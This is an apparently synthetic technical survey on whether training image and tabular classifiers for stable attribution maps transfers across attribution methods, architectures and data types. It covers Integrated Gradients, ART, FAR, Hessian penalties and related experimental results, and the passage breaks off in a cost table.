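# Does training a model for stable explanations carry over to other attribution methods, architectures and kinds of data?

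## What is a stable explanation, and what would it mean for stability training to transfer?

An attribution method scores each feature of a single input by how much it contributed to a trained model's output. In an image, the features are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. In a loan application, the features are the columns of a table. The full set of scores is called an attribution map or saliency map. People use these maps to check what a model relied on. For example, a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led a classifier to label it malignant.

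Small changes to the input can greatly change such a map without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed this with a photograph that an image classifier correctly labelled as a trailer truck. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 intensity levels, too little for a viewer to notice. The label stayed the same, but the highest scores moved to a cloud above the truck, where the researchers had intended them to go. This worked with all three attribution methods they tried. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map of one picture show the words "this explanation was manipulated" while every class probability stayed almost constant. In their main experiment, they altered 100 images for each of six attribution methods so that each image's map imitated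 the map of another, randomly chosen image, and no classifications changed.

Stability training is any change to a model's training that aims to keep its maps nearly the same under such small changes. Researchers usually design it with one attribution method in mind, often Integrated Gradients. But someone may later want to use a different method on the model, or apply the same training to a different type of network or to hospital records instead of photographs. Transfer means that the training also improves stability in one of these other settings. Whether it does depends a good deal on how stability is measured, so the definitions come first.

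### How attribution methods compute their scores

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ features, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class it predicts, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

Gradient-based methods use derivatives of the output. The simplest is the input gradient, often with its sign dropped:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in feature $i$. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, but it can miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, although the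 feature is responsible for the whole output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1 - t)\,x' + t\,x\big) \, dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the one-feature network, with a baseline of 0, the feature correctly gets a score of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

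Several methods related to these two appear later. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in an image network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap of regions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass a quantity backward from layer to layer using their own rules. In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) treat propagation methods as a separate family, though in *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out that these methods are closely related mathematically to gradient times input.

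Perturbation-based methods use no derivatives. They alter the input and record what happens to the output. Occlusion replaces a patch $p$ of features with some reference value, such as grey or zero, and takes the drop:

$$\phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(x_{p \to \mathrm{ref}})$$

LIME makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. If the features are added to a baseline one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. An exact calculation for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, or about a million for 20 features, so KernelSHAP estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample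 of masked inputs.

Attention-based methods apply to transformers, networks in which each layer mixes information between words or image patches according to a table of attention weights. These methods treat large weights as a sign of importance. One such method, attention rollout, multiplies the tables across layers to trace the weights back to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so one cannot tell from the weights alone what the model used.

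### The attribution attack

An attribution map is stable at an input if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. The definition requires the same prediction because, if a small change flips the label, the explanation of the label should change too. A stable prediction and a stable map are separate properties, as the truck example shows.

Ghorbani and colleagues turned the search for instability into an optimisation problem. With $\delta$ for the change to the input and $D$ for a measure of how different two maps are, the attack is

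$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{class}(x + \delta) = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

The first constraint keeps every feature within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack starts at the original image and takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$ fastest, and clips the image whenever a pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. It returns the image with the largest $D$ among those along the way that keep the label.

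To increase $D$, the attack needs the network's second derivative, which measures how the gradient changes. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero almost everywhere, so both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then test the resulting image on the original network.

$D$ comes in three versions. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the $k$ features that ranked highest at the start. The mass-centre attack pushes the map's centre of gravity as far across the image as it can. The targeted attack raises the scores inside a chosen region, which is how the cloud came to light up. Dombrowski and colleagues instead fix an entire target map $\phi^t$ and minimise

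$$\|\phi(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - \phi^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the altered image and $g$ stands for the network's full vector of outputs. The second term holds all the outputs in place, a stricter demand than keeping the label, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same worst case to define stability, which it calls attributional robustness, as 1 minus the largest dissimilarity that any permitted change can cause. Max-sensitivity, another common measure, is the largest distance between the input's map and the map for any point within a given radius of the input. Nobody can compute these maxima exactly for a large network. An attack yields only the worst change it happened to find, so a weak attack makes a model look more stable than it is.

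The maps change a lot even when the perturbation is random, not found by search. Ghorbani and colleagues also raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random. On average over 512 ImageNet photographs, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 under each of the three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance.

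### Two scores, worked by hand

Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two maps have in common. Kendall's tau compares the whole ordering. It goes through every pair of features and checks whether both maps put the pair in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

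Kendall's tau runs from 1 when two orderings are identical to −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, a similar measure, while Singh and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues report both Kendall's tau and top-k intersection.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the applicant's income then changes by a trivial amount. The application is still rejected, with these scores:

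| Feature | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 2 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Account age | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Number of cards | 0.05 | 5 | 0.18 | 3 |

For $k = 3$, the top features were income, debt and missed payments before, and missed payments, income and number of cards afterwards. Two features appear in both lists, so the top-3 intersection is 2/3, or 67%.

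The five features form ten pairs, four of which switched order: income and missed payments, debt and missed payments, debt and number of cards, and account age and number of cards. The other six kept their order. Kendall's tau is therefore (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, not far above the 0 expected from two unrelated orderings.

Two reorderings can have the same tau but different top-3 intersections. If the order afterwards had been missed payments, debt, income, number of cards, account age, there would again be four switched pairs and a tau of 0.2, but the top three features would be the same, so the top-3 intersection would be 100%. An applicant who only wants to know the main reasons for the rejection would find this second map much less troubling. Both scores also measure only changes in rank, not how far the numbers moved, which is one of several doubts about them that affect how to test a claim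 of transfer.

### Stability, agreement and faithfulness

Stability compares one method's map with the same method's map at a nearby input. Agreement compares the maps of two methods at the same input. Faithfulness compares a map with the model, and is much the hardest of the three to measure, because no one has the correct map to hand. A common test removes the highest-scored features and checks whether the output drops as much as the scores imply. Infidelity is a more formal version: for random changes $I$ to the input, it is the average of

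$$\Big(I^\top \phi(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2$$

that is, the squared gap between the drop in output that the scores predict and the drop that really occurs. Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, after which a faithful map should look different.

Any of the three properties can hold while the other two fail. In the cases below, we judge faithfulness by the effect of setting a feature to zero.

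For stability alone, imagine a procedure that gives the centre of every picture a high score, whatever the model. Nothing could be more stable. The map is also worthless as an explanation, and it matches no serious method except by luck. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back, has part of this defect: Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which its maps looked much the same after the weights had become random. (It does not even get stability in return. It was one of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated.)

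Two attribution methods can agree on an explanation that is both wrong and unstable. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1\,x_2$ and the input (1.01, 1), so that the output is 1.1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1.0, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by only 0.1. But the model is flat in $x_1$ beyond 1, so the input gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0.1). Both methods wrongly indicate that only $x_2$ matters. If $x_1$ drops to 0.99, the output changes only slightly, to 1.09, but the gradient becomes (1, 0.1) and gradient times input becomes (0.99, 0.1), which reverses the ranking under both methods.

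An explanation can be faithful without being stable when the model itself switches between features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ if a third feature $x_3$ is positive and $x_2$ otherwise, and let $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Occlusion with a reference value of zero gives the map (1, 0, 0) at $x_3 = 0.01$ and (0, 1, 0) at $x_3 = -0.01$, although the output is 1 both times. Both maps are correct because the model switches from using $x_1$ to using $x_2$. SmoothGrad, with noise much larger than 0.01, would give roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0) at both inputs. It is more stable than occlusion here, but it describes the model's behaviour around each input rather than at the input itself.

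Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results much like that last case. They argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the difference between the maps comes from the network. This is the main argument for changing the training, because if the attribution method were at fault, it would make more sense to fix the method and leave the model as it is.

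Two attribution methods can disagree without either having failed. Even one method can give different maps for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0), but gives (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs from that baseline. Both maps are valid relative to their baselines. Different methods can also split credit differently from the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. They regard the choice between the two as somewhat subjective. So there is no reason to require that stability training make LIME's maps look like those of Integrated Gradients. It could make both methods' maps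 more stable without bringing them closer together.

### Four kinds of transfer

Let $s_B(f)$ be the average stability of method $B$ on model $f$, for instance the mean top-k intersection under attack. Let $f_0$ be a model with ordinary training and $f_A$ the same network after stability training designed around method $A$. The transfer to $B$ is the difference

$$s_B(f_A) - s_B(f_0)$$

To tell whether stability transferred to method $B$, we need $B$'s stability score on the ordinary model as well as on the new one. Suppose that the training raises the stability score of Integrated Gradients from 40% to 80%, and that occlusion scores 75% on the new model. If occlusion already scored 74% on the ordinary model, almost nothing transferred, because occlusion was stable to begin with.

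This formula directly describes transfer to another attribution method. The smallest change is from one gradient-based method to another. Moving to occlusion, LIME or KernelSHAP is a larger change, since those methods depend on the model's output at inputs with features missing, and these inputs may be far from any where training made the model more stable. Attention maps depend on internal weights that a training objective for input gradients may not affect.

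Testing transfer to another kind of input change also uses a model that has already been trained for stability. The training may have used changes of one size, under one limit such as "no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$". The user may face larger changes, random noise, or natural variation such as a shift in the data, which Nielsen and colleagues mention alongside attacks. The attack's target also matters, because an image altered to disturb Integrated Gradients is not the worst case for LIME.

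Stability is a property of a model's particular weights, so it cannot be transferred directly from a convolutional network to a transformer. The training method might still transfer, which can be tested by training the new network with the same objective and checking whether its attribution maps gain as much stability. Gradient-based objectives don't work for some models, such as decision trees. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere and there is nothing for the objective to stabilize.

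Moving to another kind of data also requires retraining, and the definition of a small change may need to be revised. You can add 8 to a pixel value, but it makes no sense to add 0.03 to a category such as "married". Ivankay and colleagues raise this problem about the method of Singh and colleagues, which rewards a match between the input and its gradient and so has no obvious form for categorical variables or text. Medical images also consist of pixels, but a change that is invisible in an ordinary photograph may completely cover a faint lesion.

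## How are models trained to give stable explanations?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $\ell(x, y)$, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label $y$ of an input $x$. Stability training keeps this loss but evaluates it at altered inputs, adds a penalty to it, or changes the network's components. Some of these changes use a particular attribution method. When a change uses none, any gain in stability is a side effect, and it is harder to guess which attribution methods should benefit.

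### Adversarial training

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect predictions, and no attribution map appears in its objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

For each training image, an inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), alternates between stepping and clipping, as the attribution attack does. It needs only first derivatives because it raises the loss rather than the difference between two attribution maps.

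Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, explain why such training should affect attribution maps at all. Write $\tilde x$ for the altered copy $x + \delta$, and compute Integrated Gradients for the loss instead of the class score, with the original image as the baseline. By completeness, the scores add up to $\ell(\tilde x, y) - \ell(x, y)$, and therefore

$$\max_{\tilde x} \ell(\tilde x, y) = \ell(x, y) + \max_{\tilde x} \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x \to \tilde x)$$

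Adversarial training thus already penalises attributions, but only their sum. Chen and colleagues call this control weak because scores of opposite sign cancel. If one pixel scores +5 and another −5, the penalty is zero. They also prove that this cannot happen in a one-layer network with a suitable loss, a guarantee that deeper networks lack. In the one-layer case, the worst change pushes every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores have the same sign.

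Adversarial training often makes explanations much more stable, but not always. When Chen and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients maps on a small set of flower photographs, the top-1,000 intersection was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with adversarial training, while accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. On photographs of house numbers, however, Singh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the top-100 intersection from 60% to 40% and left Kendall's tau almost unchanged.

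The random starting weights also affect how stable a model's explanations are. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from seven kinds of initial weights. Six of the adversarially trained networks classified between 93.6% and 94.0% of attacked digits correctly, but the top-50 intersection of their input gradients ranged from 11% to 40%. Networks whose predictions are about equally robust can evidently differ widely in how stable their maps are.

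### Penalising Integrated Gradients

To stop scores from cancelling, Chen and colleagues replace the sum with the sum of absolute values, written $\|\cdot\|_1$. Their first objective, IG-NORM, adds this to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} \big\| \mathrm{IG}(x \to \tilde x) \big\|_1 \Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their second, IG-SUM-NORM, adds it to the adversarial loss, so that the same altered image has to be bad for both the prediction and the attributions:

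$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde x} \Big\{ \ell(\tilde x, y) + \lambda \big\| \mathrm{IG}(x \to \tilde x) \big\|_1 \Big\} \Big]$$

The penalty measures something slightly different from the change a user would see in the map. A user normally compares two maps computed from the same black baseline, whereas the penalty uses the attributions from $x$ to $\tilde x$. Suppose the function is $x_1 x_2$ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.25, 0.8). The output is 1 at both points, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5) at both, so the user's map doesn't change. But the attributions from the first point to the second are (0.225, −0.225), which gives a penalty of 0.45. The map can also change while the penalty is zero, if the function is flat between the two points but has different gradients along their paths from the black baseline.

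Each training step starts with an attack step, which holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to find an altered image with a large penalty. The gradient step then holds that image fixed and updates the weights. Both steps require second derivatives because they differentiate Integrated Gradients, which the program computes by summing gradients at points along a line. With only one point on the line, the penalty reduces to input-gradient regularisation, an older technique that keeps the gradient of the loss small.

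The extra term improved on adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the top-100 intersection was 39% with ordinary training, 46% with adversarial training, 59% with IG-NORM and 72% with IG-SUM-NORM. Chen and colleagues describe their gain in attribution stability as consistent across their four datasets. This is true for top-k intersection, but by Kendall's tau, IG-NORM scored slightly below adversarial training on both Fashion-MNIST and the flowers.

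They also acknowledge that the optimisation does not work well. When training stopped on MNIST, the loss was about 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training became very unstable as they made the networks deeper, which they suspect was caused by the second derivatives. The objective might therefore be better than the results suggest, but nobody can tell because the optimisation stopped so far from its goal.

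Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that IG-NORM treats a given change in score the same for every pixel, although changes in important pixels damage the map more. They weight each change by the pixel's original score, unless the change runs against the sign of that score. (Their derivation equates $\mathrm{IG}(x \to \tilde x)$ with the difference between two maps from a black baseline. The totals are equal, but the scores for each feature need not be, as the example above shows.) A second penalty pushes the map for the correct class to concentrate on few pixels and the map for the most likely wrong class to spread evenly over the image. Their reason is that objects in photographs are compact. The training therefore depends on an assumption about images as well as on the attribution method.

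### ART and its detour through the image

Singh and colleagues start from the plain input gradient. Let $G(x) = \nabla f_y(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's score. Stability requires $G(x + \delta)$ to stay close to $G(x)$. Their idea is to compare both gradients with the images themselves. Adding and subtracting the two images changes nothing:

$$G(x+\delta) - G(x) = \big[G(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[G(x) - x\big] + \delta$$

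The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|G(x+\delta) - G(x)\| \le \|G(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \|G(x) - x\| + \|\delta\|$$

Both gaps between gradient and image are at most the largest such gap within the permitted range, because $\delta = 0$ is itself a permitted change. This gives the bound:

$$\max_\delta \|G(x+\delta) - G(x)\| \le 2 \max_\delta \|G(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \max_\delta \|\delta\|$$

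If the gradient looks like the image everywhere near $x$, it can't change much there, because the image doesn't. The bound describes this way of getting stable gradients, which is rather demanding, but gradients can also be stable without looking like the image. A linear model, for example, has the same gradient at every input, and that gradient may look nothing like any image.

ART, short for attributional robustness training, turns this into a triplet loss, a type of loss that pulls one thing towards an anchor and pushes another away. The anchor is the image. The loss pulls the gradient of the correct class, $G_y$, towards it and pushes away $G_j$, the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class $j$:

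$$L_{\mathrm{attr}}(x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(G_y(x), x) - d(G_j(x), x)\big)\Big), \qquad d(u, x) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot x}{\|u\|\,\|x\|}$$

The distance $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If both gradients are equally far from the image, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the cosine between the gradient and the image is 0.5 for the correct class and −0.1 for the wrong one, the loss drops to about 0.44.

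One training step then runs as follows, with the settings that Singh and colleagues used for most of their datasets:

1. Add random noise of at most 8/255 to each pixel.
2. Take three steps that raise $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$, clipping the image to the permitted range after each.
3. At the resulting image, find the highest-scoring wrong class and compute the gradients of both class scores.
4. Add half of $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$ to the ordinary classification loss, both at the altered image, and update the weights.

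The inner search looks for perturbations that reduce the alignment between the gradient and the image. It doesn't try to change the prediction, and it never compares two attribution maps.

The loss also doesn't minimise the bound itself. Cosine distance ignores length, so a gradient that points in the same direction as the image but is 100 times too long has a distance of 0, while $\|G(x) - x\|$ is large. Singh and colleagues point out that for vectors of length 1, the squared ordinary distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. So if every vector is rescaled to length 1, the same argument limits how much the gradient's direction can change, but not its length. This may be enough for top-k intersection and Kendall's tau, since neither depends on a map's overall scale. The part of the loss that pushes away from the wrong class has no counterpart in the bound.

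Their comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, suggests that departing from the derived bound helped more than the bound itself. When they minimised the bound as derived, the top-100 intersection under attack was 68%, no better than the 69% from adversarial training. Penalising the change in the gradient directly gave 75%. Switching the bound to cosine distance gave 91%, and the full triplet loss gave 93%. They believe cosine distance helps because it avoids a mismatch in scale between gradients and pixel values.

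Comparing gradients with the image also makes the training depend on how the image encodes brightness. Sarkar and colleagues note that the training draws attribution away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or something bright lies elsewhere in the picture. Ivankay and colleagues argue that ART gets little training signal on MNIST because most pixels there are black, and a black pixel has the value zero and adds nothing to the product of gradient and image. This slightly overstates the problem, since a large gradient at a black pixel still lengthens $G$ and so lowers the cosine. But their MNIST results support the concern, as ART's top-50 intersection was 52%, the same as for adversarial training.

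### FAR: penalising the change in the map itself

Ivankay and colleagues take the definition of stability and put it straight into the objective. Their framework, FAR, has two versions. One leaves the classification loss at the original image and penalises the worst change in the map:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \Big\{ \ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} D\big(\phi(\tilde x), \phi^t\big) \Big\}$$

The other looks for a single altered image that is bad for both:

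$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\tilde x} \Big\{ \ell(\tilde x, y) + \lambda D\big(\phi(\tilde x), \phi^t\big) \Big\}$$

The target $\phi^t$ is normally the map of the original image, although one could also supply a map that an expert considers correct.

The earlier objectives are special cases. Setting $\lambda = 0$ in the second version gives adversarial training. The first version becomes IG-NORM when the attribution method is Integrated Gradients with the original image as baseline and $D$ is the sum of absolute differences, because an image's attributions are all zero when it is its own baseline. ART's penalty fits less naturally, since the "attribution map" has to be a difference of cosines between gradients and image, and there is no target map.

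Ivankay and colleagues build two new objectives from the framework, AAT from the first version and AdvAAT from the second. Both use Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so they compare the maps that a user would actually see. For $D$ they would have liked a rank measure, but ranks jump when two scores swap places and have no useful derivative. They substitute the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two maps:

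$$D = 1 - \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

This is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 0.5 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

On MNIST, AAT raised the top-50 intersection from 43% to 76% and kept 98.4% accuracy, but an attack on the predictions reduced that accuracy to 0. A model can therefore have stable maps even when its predictions are fragile. AdvAAT reached a top-50 intersection of 77% and still classified 77% of the attacked digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, AAT raised the top-100 intersection from 17% to 86% but lost more accuracy than on MNIST, falling from 90% to 74%.

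In principle, FAR accepts any smooth attribution method and any smooth measure of dissimilarity. This is the broadest claim in this line of work, but it is mostly untested because both AAT and AdvAAT use Integrated Gradients. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs of the network, both of which have ordinary derivatives, although Ivankay and colleagues class occlusion as non-differentiable and leave it to future work. The harder problem is probably the amount of computation, because each patch needs its own run of the network at every step of the inner search.

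### Why ReLU gets in the way

All the objectives that search for an unstable gradient map have the same problem as the attribution attack, which is that the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The network is linear in pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. The search therefore has no information about which direction to move, even when a jump is nearby.

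The usual smooth replacement is Softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is positive everywhere, with a peak of $\beta/4$ at $z = 0$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is. At $\beta = 50$, the value used in ART, the second derivative is 12.5 at zero but only 0.33 at $z = 0.1$ and practically zero at $z = 0.5$. The function is then very close to ReLU, but the search gets a signal only near the bend. A small $\beta$ spreads the signal more widely but makes the function noticeably different from ReLU.

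Researchers differ in where they use Softplus. Singh and colleagues compute the gradients in $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$ with Softplus and the classification loss with ReLU. Ivankay and colleagues use ReLU for both the classification loss and the maps, and Softplus only for the second derivative. They found that the measured stability of an ordinary network changed considerably with $\beta$. They also found that at extreme values the second derivatives vanish and the attack fails to find good altered images, which makes the network look more stable than it is.

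### Making the model less curved

If jumps in the gradient cause unstable explanations, one could also smooth the function and skip the search. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues did this without retraining, by replacing ReLU with Softplus only while computing the explanation map. They showed that for a one-layer network this is nearly equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input, and in their experiments it gave similar stability with much less computation.

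The training version followed a year later. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive it from the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the class score with respect to pairs of input features. As the input moves along a path, the gradient changes at a rate set by $H$. If the size of $H$ never exceeds $H^*$, then

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(\tilde x)\| \le H^* \times \text{length of the path from } x \text{ to } \tilde x$$

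Size here means the Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They propose three ways to reduce it.

The direct way adds $\|H\|_F^2$ to the loss. An exact calculation takes one backward pass per pixel, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They avoid this with a random vector $v$ whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, because

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \|Hv\|^2, \qquad Hv = \nabla\big(v \cdot \nabla f(x)\big)$$

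One backward pass gives $\nabla f$ and another gives $Hv$, and over many images the errors of the estimate average out.

The other two ways reduce the weights and $\beta$, both of which can make the Hessian large. For a single unit $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w \cdot x)$, the Hessian's Frobenius norm is at most $\beta \|w\|^2 / 4$, so halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter and halving $\beta$ cuts it to a half. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar limit for fully connected networks with many layers, and recommend training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and Softplus activations. They also extend the argument for weight decay to ReLU networks.

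On CIFAR-10, the combination of all three gave the most stable gradient maps. The main test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range. It did not search for the worst change, so it is weaker evidence than the attacks on ART or AAT.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise only the direction in which the curvature is greatest. Their Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) adds the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. For a ReLU network they use an approximate formula for that Hessian:

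$$\tilde H = W \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) W^\top$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. The expression contains only first derivatives because the class scores are linear within each flat piece. The only curvature comes from the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1(1 - p_1)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$, where $p_1$ is the probability of one class and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two gradients. Training can lower it by bringing the gradients closer together or by making the model more confident, since the factor $p_1(1 - p_1)$ falls from 0.09 at $p_1 = 0.9$ to about 0.01 at $p_1 = 0.99$. The formula also leaves out the jumps between flat pieces, which cause the instability in the class score itself. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report more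 stable maps on real networks without a significant loss of accuracy. SSR also takes less compute than IG-NORM because it needs no inner search.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) later introduced R2ET, which aims to keep the ranking of features stable. The paper compares it on one architecture with weight decay, Softplus, SSR and both the exact and the estimated Hessian penalty. It describes the exact penalty as "very time-consuming".

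### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

More recent work has gone back to adversarial training and changed the network around it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, insert a small block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$ of 3 by 3 cells, recombines the blurred maps with a learned layer, and adds the result to the original:

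$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(\mathcal{G}(A)\big)$$

Adding the block does not change the adversarial training objective. The experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished classes of ImageNet photographs), with the input gradient and Integrated Gradients as the attribution methods.

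When they added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing improved them further. They measured this with structural similarity, which compares two images by local patterns. A second measure, relative output stability, gave a different picture. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and takes the largest ratio near the input, so lower is better:

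| Relative output stability | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

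Adversarial training made this score worse in all six comparisons. Smoothing recovered part of the loss each time, but the score remained worse than with ordinary training. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a real trade-off, in which the maps fluctuate although the class scores hardly move. The ratio itself may explain part of the result, because adversarial training steadies the class scores and so shrinks the denominator. If the change in the map fell from 10% to 5% while the change in the class scores fell from 1 to 0.4, the ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.125 even though the map had become twice as stable.

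Accuracy on ImageNette fell sharply, from 96% with ordinary training to 71% with adversarial training and 67% with the smoothed version. Faithfulness, tested by removing the highest-scored pixels, stayed about the same or improved in most comparisons, but for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

They also showed input-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three models for 20 images on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model was which. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed model's map the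 easiest to understand, against 27% for adversarial training and 15% for ordinary training. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks. The students did not compare maps before and after a small change to the image, and could not check whether the model used the highlighted pixels. Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to LIME, SHAP or transformers.

The costs in this table come on top of the single forward and backward pass of ordinary training.

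| Objective | Attribution method built in | Extra cost per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | An inner search, typically 7 to 40 steps, with first derivatives only |
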